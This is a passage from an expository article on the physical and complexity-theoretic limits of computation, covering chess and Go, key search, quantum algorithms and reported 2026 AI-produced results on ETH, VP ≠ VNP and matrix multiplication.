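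Seth Lloyd combined such limits in 2000 to describe an "ultimate laptop", a one-litre computer with a mass of 1 kg. He assumed that all of its mass-energy, E = mc², goes into computation, which gives about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. For memory he used the entropy of that much energy in a litre, about 10^31 bits, far below the Bekenstein limit. Its contents would be hotter than 500 million degrees, and unless something held the heat in, it would radiate about as much power as the Sun. It would also have to work almost entirely in parallel, because each bit could change several billion times in the time light takes to cross the device.

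The speed limit is less secure than the other two. In 2017, Stephen Jordan described idealised quantum systems that compute arbitrarily fast at low average energy, because their successive states need not be perfectly distinguishable. He argued that establishing a speed limit requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast information can travel.

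In 2002 Lloyd applied the same reasoning to the observable universe. Since the Big Bang, it can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits, assuming gravity stores no information. The number of operations is roughly the square of the ratio of the universe's age to the Planck time. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates and cover only the past.

### Chess and Go against the bounds

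Neither speed nor energy rules out a complete table for chess. If each entry takes 10,000 operations, the ultimate laptop would fill the table in about a hundredth of a second. For the same number of operations, an ordinary machine at room temperature that erased one bit per operation would need at least 1.4 × 10^28 J, which the Sun gives off in 36 seconds.

Lloyd's laptop doesn't have enough memory to hold the table for chess. At two bits per position, the table takes about 10^45 bits, 45 trillion times what the laptop can hold. That many one-litre laptops would make a cube more than 3.5 km on a side. Even the Bekenstein limit for one kilogram in a litre is about 600 times too small.

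Real machines are much further away. One that filled in 10^18 entries a second would take 1.5 × 10^19 years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Even if all of that growth were raw speed, ten years of it would bring the time down to 1.5 billion years.

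A weak solution of chess could take far less computation. The number of positions examined in the checkers search was roughly the total number of positions raised to the power of two-thirds. If the same relation held for chess, the search would examine about 6 × 10^29 positions, which would take the machine above some 20,000 years. This is a crude guess from one game, and nobody knows the true figure.

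For Go, the number of positions exceeds Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe by a factor of about 10^50, so no machine could list them, let alone store their values. But this bound covers only methods that visit every position, and a proof can sometimes avoid doing so. In Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, a short proof shows that the first player can win on a board of any size. The game can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy to win. The proof doesn't give the winning moves. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the value of the empty Go board or proved that none exists.

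### Trying every key

The encryption standard AES-256 uses a 256-bit secret key, so an attacker who tries every key must test 2^256, or about 10^77. If each test erases just one bit at room temperature, the search takes about 3 × 10^56 J, nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun gives off in its lifetime. On average the right key would turn up halfway through, and cooling the machine to 3 K would cut the energy by a factor of 100, but neither reduction would make the search feasible.

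For a 128-bit key, the same calculation gives about 10^18 J, or around 1 per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year. Landauer's bound therefore doesn't rule out trying every key, though real computers use far more energy than the bound requires.

The bound also applies only to an attacker who tries keys one by one. In an online debate around 2016, lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, argued that people could use encryption to keep their messages secret even from a superintelligence. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that it would get around the encryption, for example by hacking the computers at either end or sending a drone to pick up the sound of someone typing. In response, lazygraduatestudent said that an AI that needs physical access is not omnipotent, and that its opponents at least know what to guard. Both points seem right, but guarding every device is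 much harder than choosing a long key.

An attacker might also find a mathematical weakness in the cipher. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies added that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A superintelligence could make more such discoveries, and the energy needed to try each key would not prevent it from doing so.

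### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that destroy information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't show which of the other three input pairs produced it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backward. The Toffoli gate, for example, passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again undoes the step.

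Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done without erasing information. The machine records every step, copies out the answer, and then runs backward to clear the record. Bennett's simplest version roughly doubles the time and needs memory proportional to the number of steps. Later versions need much less memory but somewhat more time.

A reversible key search could therefore use far less than 3 × 10^56 J, with no fixed minimum energy per key. It would have to run slowly to keep friction-like losses small, and correcting errors caused by noise would still erase bits, which takes energy. It would also have to test all the keys, which would take more than 10^51 years at 10^18 keys a second.

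The speed bound is much weaker here. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform 2^256 operations in about 36 seconds. The search is infeasible because any computer that engineers know how to build would be far slower.

### Trading memory for time

A program that is short of memory can throw away intermediate results and compute them again when it needs them. In 2025 Ryan Williams proved that this works far more generally than expected. If a Turing machine can compute something in t steps, another machine can compute it with only about √(t log t) memory. The previous general bound, from the 1970s, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the memory needed drops from about 25 billion squares of tape to about 6 million.

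The proof cuts the computation into roughly √t stretches of about √t steps each. The machine can't travel more than about √t squares along its tape within one stretch, so the outcome of each stretch depends directly on only a few earlier ones. To find the final result, the new machine recomputes the stretches it depends on, then the stretches those depend on, and so on. A naive version of this saves no memory, because the machine may have to hold √t symbols at each of √t levels. But James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way for the levels to share memory. The program adds a new value to whatever a location already stores, computes with the sum, and later subtracts the value to restore the old contents.

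Saving memory this way takes an enormous amount of time. If a Turing machine could fill in the chess table in 10^50 steps, Williams's method would need on the order of 10^26 bits, which fits easily into Lloyd's laptop, but it could take something like 2 to the power 10^26 steps. For chess, following one line of play at a time is a better trade-off, since it needs only enough memory for one game. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search might get through Shannon's 10^120 lines by examining 10^60. At one operation per line, the laptop would take almost 60 years to do this, and the result would cover only games cut off at 40 moves.

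Williams's theorem also implies that some problems a machine can solve with memory s require nearly s² steps, whatever program it runs.

### What quantum computers change

A quantum computer can hold a combination of many possible answers at once, each with a number called an amplitude. Reading the result produces one answer at random, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. Combining every answer therefore helps only if the algorithm then increases the right answer's amplitude.

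Lov Grover published a quantum search method in 1996. To search four items, the machine starts with an amplitude of 1/2 for each. It reverses the sign for the item that passes the test, which leaves 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and -1/2, with an average of 1/4. It then reflects every amplitude about that average, so the first three become 0 and the last becomes 1, and the machine finds the item with certainty after one test. For N items, the method takes about √N rounds.

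Grover's algorithm would reduce a search of 2^256 keys to about 2^128 rounds. At a billion rounds a second, that would still take more than 10^21 years. Splitting the work among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster. For a 100-city travelling salesman problem, applying the algorithm to all 10^158 orders would take about 10^79 rounds, while Bellman's method on an ordinary computer takes about 10^34 steps. Go would also remain infeasible, because it has, by a common estimate, 10^360 lines of play, and quantum methods for evaluating a game tree also give a square-root speedup at best.

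Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can beat Grover's if all it can do is test candidates. A bigger speed-up has to exploit some structure in the problem. Peter Shor's factoring algorithm, for example, exploits repetition. To factor 15, it can use the powers of 7. Dividing them by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which repeat every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer has no known fast way to find how often the remainders repeat, but a quantum computer can find this by making the wrong answers cancel out.

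No such structure is known for NP-hard problems in general. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) notes that decades of effort have produced no fast quantum or classical algorithms for these problems, or for the lattice problems behind "post-quantum" encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. But weeks later Anthropic announced a quantum method for attacking post-quantum encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A group that assesses such research considers the threat largely hypothetical for now.

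### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In November 2026, an AI-written proof appeared for a conjecture that makes precise the idea that exponential quantum speedups require structured problems. The conjecture is only about queries, the number of times an algorithm looks at its input. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to show that for yes-or-no questions about random bits, quantum computers never need exponentially fewer queries than ordinary ones, except on a small fraction of inputs.

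They turned this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm makes t queries, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2t in the input bits. A bit's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. In the polynomial x₁x₂, for example, flipping x₁ changes the value by 1 when x₂ is 1 and not at all when x₂ is 0, so the influence of x₁ is 1/2. The conjecture is that every low-degree polynomial whose values stay between 0 and 1 and vary appreciably has a bit with substantial influence. If this is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum algorithm by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value and repeating until the polynomial is almost constant.

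In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) proves that some bit has influence at least (ε/d)^7, where d is the degree and ε is the variance. An unreleased Anthropic model running in the research system of his employer, the start-up Physical Superintelligence, produced the mathematics. The resulting simulation of t quantum queries makes at most (4t)^8 ε^-14 δ^-8 queries, where ε is now the allowed error and δ is the fraction of inputs on which it may fail. This bound is polynomial, but for ten quantum queries, with ε and δ both at 0.1, it is about 7 × 10^34, so the simulation is useless as a practical replacement for a quantum computer.

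Lean has checked the main theorem. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) notes that a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original conjecture, and that the proof had not been peer reviewed as of 7 November. A news item on Root.cz also reports that independent review was still to come. Such review matters more than usual here because an earlier attempt, announced in 2019, was wrong.

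Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he has not yet understood the proof but believes it because it was checked in Lean and specialists have gone through it. Four of those specialists, Blanc and colleagues, wrote their own exposition, which they do not intend to submit to a journal. They used Anthropic's public models in writing it but took no money from either company. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder had spent four months on another route, with help from ChatGPT, when Turturean's paper supplied the step they were missing. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), their preprint, reproves the part of Turturean's paper that they need. It is only a few pages long, so other mathematicians can check it more easily. The result looks solid but has not yet been formally reviewed.

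If the result stands, it limits every quantum algorithm of this type, including any that a superintelligence might design, but the type is narrow. Aaronson stresses that the result has no effect on Shor's algorithm, whose input is highly patterned, or on simulations of physics and chemistry. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that when the task is to find something, a quantum algorithm can need exponentially fewer queries than a classical one, even on random data.

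### Playing well without a solution

None of these limits has stopped computers from beating people at chess and Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second. At that speed it could examine at most 36 billion positions in three minutes, a negligible fraction of the roughly 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. Deep Blue looked some moves ahead and then estimated who stood better. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used neural networks to choose promising moves and judge positions, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero beat the leading chess engine of the time while examining only about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as that engine.

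Play of this kind can still have serious weaknesses that a perfect player would not have. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program, using a trick that another program had found by playing against it.

lazygraduatestudent suspects that even a galaxy-sized quantum computer might not work out who wins from a random Go position before the heat death of the universe. But an AI might be content with "consistently crushing humans", who can't solve the position either. In checkers, a program reached that level long before the exact answer was known. Schaeffer's Chinook won the man–machine world title in 1994, thirteen years before his group solved the game. Chess and Go engines now beat the best human players in ordinary matches, and nobody has solved either game.

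## Boolean satisfiability: a hardness assumption that AI models claim to have refuted

Researchers have proved that n × n chess takes exponential time, but for most hard problems of practical interest, the only evidence that no fast method exists is that nobody has found one. The best-known example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Since 1999, hundreds of papers have assumed that its worst cases take exponential time. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted this assumption.

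### A small formula

A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and a formula is true only if every clause is true. In 3-SAT, no clause has more than three entries. Here are four clauses on the variables a, b and c:

- a or b or c
- (not a) or b
- (not b) or c
- (not a) or (not c)

If a is true, b must be true to satisfy "(not a) or b", and c must then be true to satisfy "(not b) or c". But that makes "(not a) or (not c)" false, so a must be false. Then c must be true, because "a or b or c" requires it if b is false and "(not b) or c" requires it if b is true. Since b can be either true or false, two of the eight possible assignments are solutions, and the answer is "yes". Adding a fifth clause, "a or (not c)", would change the answer to "no".

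Counting the solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero shows that a solution exists. Trying every assignment takes 2^n rounds for n variables, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

### The Cook–Levin theorem

Cook and Levin proved that, for any problem in NP, a program can translate each instance into a SAT formula in polynomial time, and the formula has a solution exactly when the answer to that instance is "yes".

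The proof expresses a Turing machine's run as a formula. Every problem in NP has a program that checks evidence. Suppose the checker runs for at most 1,000 steps. It visits at most 1,001 squares of tape, so a grid of about a million cells, one for each square at each step, can record everything it does. Each variable in the formula stands for a statement such as "square 17 holds a 1 at step 40" or "the machine is in state A at step 40". The clauses express the machine's rules. For example, if the machine is on square 17 in state A at step 40, and the square holds a 0, then the square holds a 1 at step 41. An "if p and q, then r" rule is equivalent to the clause "(not p) or (not q) or r".

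Other clauses fix the input and require the checker to accept at the end, but leave the evidence unspecified. A solution to the formula then consists of a piece of evidence and a record of the checker accepting it. The formula's size grows roughly with the square of the checker's running time, so it stays polynomial.

Some of these clauses have more than three entries, but an extra variable can split them. For example, "p or q or r or s" becomes "p or q or z" and "(not z) or r or s", which have a solution in the same cases. So 3-SAT is as hard as SAT. If every clause has at most two entries, a fast method can solve the problem. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that 3-SAT was among the first problems that researchers showed to be NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would prove that P = NP, and a proof that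 no such method exists would show that P ≠ NP.

### Why P versus NP is still open

Most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in early December 2026. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out every polynomial-time program for 3-SAT, including those nobody has thought of.

The argument behind the time hierarchy theorem cannot by itself settle whether P = NP. It relies on running programs without examining how they work, so it would still hold if all the machines could consult the same oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that P = NP for machines with one oracle and P ≠ NP for machines with another, so an argument that works the same way with every oracle cannot settle the question.

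Another approach is to count gates. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Every polynomial-time program has equivalent circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length, so proving that 3-SAT needs more gates than any polynomial allows would prove P ≠ NP. Almost every function of n bits needs exponentially many gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits, but this argument doesn't identify a specific function that does. For specific functions, the best established lower bound is about 3.1n gates, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) cites a recent preprint that raises it to 3.5n. For 3-SAT, *A (17/7-o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gives a lower bound of about 2.4n. These bounds are small multiples of n, whereas proving P ≠ NP this way would require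 a bound that exceeds every fixed power of n.

### How solvers handle large formulas

Engineers solve SAT formulas every day, many with millions of variables. A chip designer might ask whether two versions of a circuit ever give different outputs for the same input. The formula describes both circuits and requires their outputs to differ. If it has no solution, the two versions always agree.

Modern solvers guess a value for one variable and work out what follows. In the small formula above, guessing that a is true forces b and c to be true, which makes a clause false. The solver traces the contradiction back to the guess and adds a new clause, "not a". In a large formula, a contradiction may come after dozens of guesses but depend on only three of them. The new clause rules out every assignment that contains those three guesses. In a formula with 1,000 variables, that eliminates one-eighth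 of all assignments, or 2^997, without the solver having to list any.

This works well on chip designs because most of their variables are gate outputs, which are determined by a much smaller number of inputs. One guess can therefore fix the values of thousands of variables. Nobody has a full theory of which formulas are easy, but Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* reproduces an interview in which the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams says that people can solve SAT "fairly well in practice".

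Solvers have also answered questions in pure mathematics. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,355 ways to colour that many numbers, yet a solver running on 800 processor cores ruled them all out in about two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

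These programs fail on some other formulas of modest size. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, the point where they go from usually having a solution to usually having none. At that ratio, a solver can fail to prove that a formula with a few hundred variables has no solution.

Another hard case is a formula with 420 variables which states that 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes with no sharing. Every clause that a standard solver learns follows from one rule, resolution, which combines "p or x" and "q or (not x)" into "p or q". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that even the shortest resolution proof that the pigeons don't fit grows exponentially with the number of holes. A solver that reasons only by resolution therefore takes exponential time on this problem, however well it chooses its guesses.

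### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some methods are far faster than trying every assignment, even in the worst case. In 1999 Uwe Schöning described one that starts with a random assignment, then repeatedly picks a false clause and flips one of its variables at random. After 3n flips, where n is the number of variables, it starts again with a new random assignment. If a 3-SAT formula has a solution, this method finds one in about (4/3)^n rounds on average. For 100 variables, that is about 3 × 10^12 rounds, compared with about 10^30 possible assignments. Later randomised methods reduced the base from 4/3 to about 1.307.

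Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that such improvements cannot bring the base arbitrarily close to 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no program solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time. (The O means that constant factors are ignored.) The randomised methods take about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.39n), so ε is probably not much above 0.39. A subexponential program for 3-SAT would refute ETH, because for every ε its running time would fall below 2^(εn) once n was large enough.

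The strong version (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which clauses have up to k entries. It states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no program solves k-SAT in O(2^((1−ε)n)) time. So as the clauses get longer, the base in the best possible running time approaches 2. Williams had publicly doubted SETH for years. His attempts to refute it failed, but some of them led to faster methods for other problems.

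ETH was useful because it let researchers argue that other problems have no fast methods. Suppose a program can turn any 3-SAT formula of size n into a network of about n points, so that finding the smallest set of points that touches every link also determines whether the formula has a solution. A subexponential method for the network problem would then solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, which is impossible if ETH is true. If the translation produces n² points instead, ETH still rules out methods whose exponent grows more slowly than the square root of the number of points. This is the case for the travelling salesman problem when the cities are points on a plane.

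A 3-SAT formula on n variables can have on the order of n³ clauses, and most translations grow with the number of clauses. In 2001 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane showed how to rewrite such a formula as a collection of formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n. The collection may contain up to 2^(δn) formulas, but δ can be arbitrarily small. With this step in place, researchers used ETH in hundreds of papers on graphs, databases, computational biology and geometry, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

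### The claims of 26 October 2026

OpenAI's paper is called *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and its only named author is "OpenAI". It describes a deterministic program, one that uses no randomness, that counts the solutions of any formula whose clauses have at most k entries, for any fixed k. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, give its running time as

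2^(C n log log n / √log n),

multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and clauses. C is a constant that depends on k, and the memory needed is polynomial. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the exponent improves to C n / √log n, with a different C. In both cases the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero, though very slowly. With C = 1, log log n / √log n is about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.38 for 10^80.

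Because the program works for every fixed k, it would refute SETH as well as ETH. It would not refute a related hypothesis about formulas with no limit on clause length, which Brunner and colleagues describe as still open.

Anthropic published its own refutation under the name "Claude (Anthropic)" a few hours after OpenAI, with the same general running time. Each company says an internal model found its method on 16 October, and Anthropic says its model worked without human input.

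OpenAI says that Lean checked its proof the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound than the one in the paper, but one still strong enough to refute ETH. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien told reporters that he expected the proof to survive, but that people still had to check whether the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the paper.

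Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organising an independent review. They have warned against treating their participation as certification and have asked OpenAI for all its raw data. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the company agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. Some have criticised the arrangement, and a day before the announcement a panel of mathematical advisers had urged companies not to appoint reviewers in advance, because this gives some researchers better access than others.

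The three organisers had mixed feelings about the news. In an AFP interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams said he felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo would have preferred that a person had made the discovery and could explain the thinking behind the method. The review was still under way when Dias and Lima published their analysis. Brunner and colleagues already treat ETH as false, so some specialists are convinced, but the claims have not yet passed formal expert review.

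### How the algorithm works

OpenAI's paper contains more than one method, and Dias and Lima explain the one in its main text. That method starts from the fact that a program can easily count the solutions to independent parts of a formula separately. If 100 variables fall into two groups of 50, and no clause contains variables from both groups, the program can count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts. This takes 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split like this, because their clauses link the variables too thoroughly.

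The method changes the clauses gradually until the formula splits. For example, the formula with clauses "a or b" and "b or c" has five solutions. Each clause scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying the two scores and adding the products over all eight assignments gives the number of solutions. If variables are also 1 for true and 0 for false, the score of "b or c" is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c), which can also be computed for values of b and c between 0 and 1.

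If we now replace b with the blend (1 − T)b + Tc in the second clause but not in the first, the total becomes 5 − 2T, a straight line with a slope of −2. At T = 1 the second clause is "c or c", which shares no variable with the first. The first clause has three solutions and the second has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Going back to T = 0 adds 2, which gives 5, the number of solutions to the original formula.

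For a large formula, the total follows a polynomial curve in T instead of a straight line. The program computes the curve's height, slope and higher rates of change at values of T where the formula nearly splits. With enough of these numbers, it can reconstruct the curve and read off the total at T = 0.

The remaining links between groups are harder to remove. The program lets clauses in one group depend on a few summaries of another group, such as how many of its variables are true, and goes through every combination of the summaries' values. Smaller groups are faster to count but need more summaries. Using fewer values of T means computing more rates of change, which is also slow. Most of the proof consists of balancing these running times so that their total exponent grows more slowly than n.

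An appendix to OpenAI's paper obtains the slightly better bounds given above with a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network. Anthropic's algorithm is recursive, and according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), each level squares the number of nodes and cuts the exponent by a constant factor. Squaring a number only doubles its logarithm, so the size has to grow enormously for each further saving, which is why the saving depends on log n and not on n.

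### How large the formula would have to be

Applying a subexponential bound to a formula of a particular size requires knowing the constant C, which OpenAI's paper doesn't give. Ignoring polynomial factors, Dias and Lima calculated how many variables a formula would need before the bounds fell below the 2^n steps of trying every assignment.

| C | General bound | Bound for few clauses per variable |
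|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^32 | about 50 |
| 3 | 10^126 | about 8,000 |
| 10 | 10^3,517 | 10^43 |

They then traced the constant C through the proof. For random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, C is about 600,000. The exponent C n / √log n is below n only when √log n is greater than C, which requires an n more than 500 billion binary digits long. Across all formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no gain unless the variables and clauses together number more than 2 to the power of a billion. A formula of that size wouldn't fit in the observable universe, which Lloyd estimated could hold about 10^90 bits.

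Trying every assignment is also a weak baseline, since the best older methods take about 1.307^n steps. Even with C = 1, the general bound would drop below 1.307^n only at about 10^79 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* estimates that no algorithm of the same "grid" type as Anthropic's would give a speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants.

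Most of these figures describe what the proofs guarantee, and the programs could run faster. Researchers may also find better constants or methods. But according to Anthropic's own paper, the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice.

Other recent improvements are just as small at realistic input sizes. On 6 October OpenAI released a method for the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n steps. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson gives the new running time as n (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a billion data points this saves about one step in three trillion, even if the new method's constant factor is no larger. In *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, but expects some to follow once people understand the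 ideas behind them.

### Neither P = NP nor broken encryption

Written as a power of 2, a polynomial running time such as n³ has an exponent of 3 log₂ n, which is about 60 for a million variables. With C = 1, the exponent in the general ETH bound is about 706,000. The new algorithms therefore don't change the status of P versus NP. Dias and Lima also prove that one version of OpenAI's method must take at least about 2^(c√n) steps on random 3-SAT formulas, for some constant c, so no better analysis could show that version to be polynomial. Their proof doesn't cover the method in the appendix.

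Most of the results that depended on ETH need only a small change. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which states that for every ε > 0, no program solves SAT formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time. The new algorithms are consistent with it because they don't lower the exponent by a fixed power of the input size. Brunner and colleagues show that the usual translations still work under this hypothesis. For the travelling salesman problem in the plane, ETH excluded every method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still excludes exponents such as n^0.49, but not √n / log n.

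Some problems fall into the remaining gap. One is to choose one person from each of k groups of k people so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. There are k^k choices, or 2^(k log₂ k), and ETH implied that no method could have an exponent that grows more slowly than k log k. The Satisfiability Hypothesis can't show this because it ignores logarithmic factors. But the new algorithms are not known to break the old limit, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out.

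The gains also disappear when writing a problem as a formula takes too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of choosing points in a network so that the chosen points form one connected piece. The natural formula uses about n log n variables for n points, so the new bound has an exponent of roughly n × √log n × log log n, which is larger than n. The usual encoding of a travelling salesman's route has the same problem, since recording each city's place in the order takes about log₂ n bits.

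Encryption doesn't depend on ETH. According to Tamindir, Williams asked OpenAI whether the algorithm affected any encryption systems, and the company replied that it had checked and was reasonably confident that it did not. A calculation for AES-256 supports that answer. Finding a key by brute force takes at most 2^256 trials. Expressing the same search as a formula requires thousands of variables for the cipher's intermediate steps. For a formula with 10,000 variables, the better of OpenAI's two bounds gives about 2^3,300 steps, even with C = 1.

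A subexponential attack does not necessarily make a cipher useless. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Subexponential methods for factoring have existed for decades, and users compensate by choosing longer keys. A 2,048-bit RSA key is about as hard to break on an ordinary computer as a 112-bit key that an attacker can find only by trying every possibility.

### Claimed proofs of limits

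The ETH algorithms would remove a limit that people had assumed. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also announced proofs of new limits.

On 23 November, both companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. VP and VNP are the counterparts of P and NP for polynomials. A family of polynomials is in VP if both its degree and the number of additions and multiplications an arithmetic circuit needs to compute it grow polynomially with the number of variables. A family is in VNP if each of its polynomials is a sum of values of a polynomial from a VP family, taken over every way of setting some extra variables to 0 or 1. The sum of clause scores that counts a formula's solutions has this form.

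The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, which have almost identical formulas. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid, each is a sum of n! products. The minus signs in the determinant let a program compute it in about n³ steps, without computing every product. The best known exact methods for the permanent take about n × 2^n steps. For n = 50, the determinant takes about 125,000 steps and the permanent about 5.6 × 10^16. If VP ≠ VNP, no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent over the usual number systems.

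One way to measure the difference is to write the permanent as the determinant of a larger grid and find how large that grid must be. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's October results include a proof that the grid's side length must grow at least as fast as n³, up from the previous quadratic bound. The November claim would imply that the side length grows faster than any polynomial.

Both companies supplied Lean proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers have confirmed Anthropic's. According to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Anthropic acknowledged when it published the work that no human mathematician had checked it. No full expert review of either proof has appeared.

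VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP. An arithmetic circuit can only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also inspect a number's digits and use them to choose its next step, so a limit on such circuits need not apply to programs. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the result could bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but that solving it will probably require new approaches. Aaronson is more hopeful, and wrote that for the first time he feels a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far away.

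On 24 November OpenAI announced a limit on matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 other methods had reduced it to about 2.371. The October release included a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, but many researchers had hoped to get arbitrarily close to 2.

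The new paper claims that 9/4 is the exact value. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that, under the theorem, any arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this minimum is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion multiplications for the school method and about 260 million for Strassen's. The theorem doesn't show that a practical method could come close to 2.8 million.

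Lean has checked a narrower version of the theorem, for circuits that don't divide, and nobody has announced an independent expert check of the rest. OpenAI warns that manuscripts in the collection may contain errors, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche*. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the optimal exponent is 2. If Sun means the same kind of circuit, at most one of the two claims can be right.

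The proof of the 9/4 limit uses the element distinctness problem, which is to decide whether a list contains any duplicates. According to the proof, faster matrix multiplication would make it possible to shrink circuits for checking several lists below their minimum possible size. Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that this step relies on a new lower bound. For inputs of size n, a Boolean circuit that finds duplicates would need at least n(log n)^a gates, for some constant a greater than 0. Lower bounds for comparable problems had been linear since the early 1970s. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result before publication.

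According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Lean has not fully checked this step. A separate preprint of 4 December states a bound of the same kind but has not been peer reviewed. Even if the bound is correct, it does not bring P ≠ NP within immediate reach, because finding duplicates is an easy problem. Sorting the list and comparing neighbours takes roughly n log n gates. The bound would still matter because it would show that researchers can prove bounds above a fixed multiple of n, and the technique might also work on harder problems.

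### Assumed and proved limits

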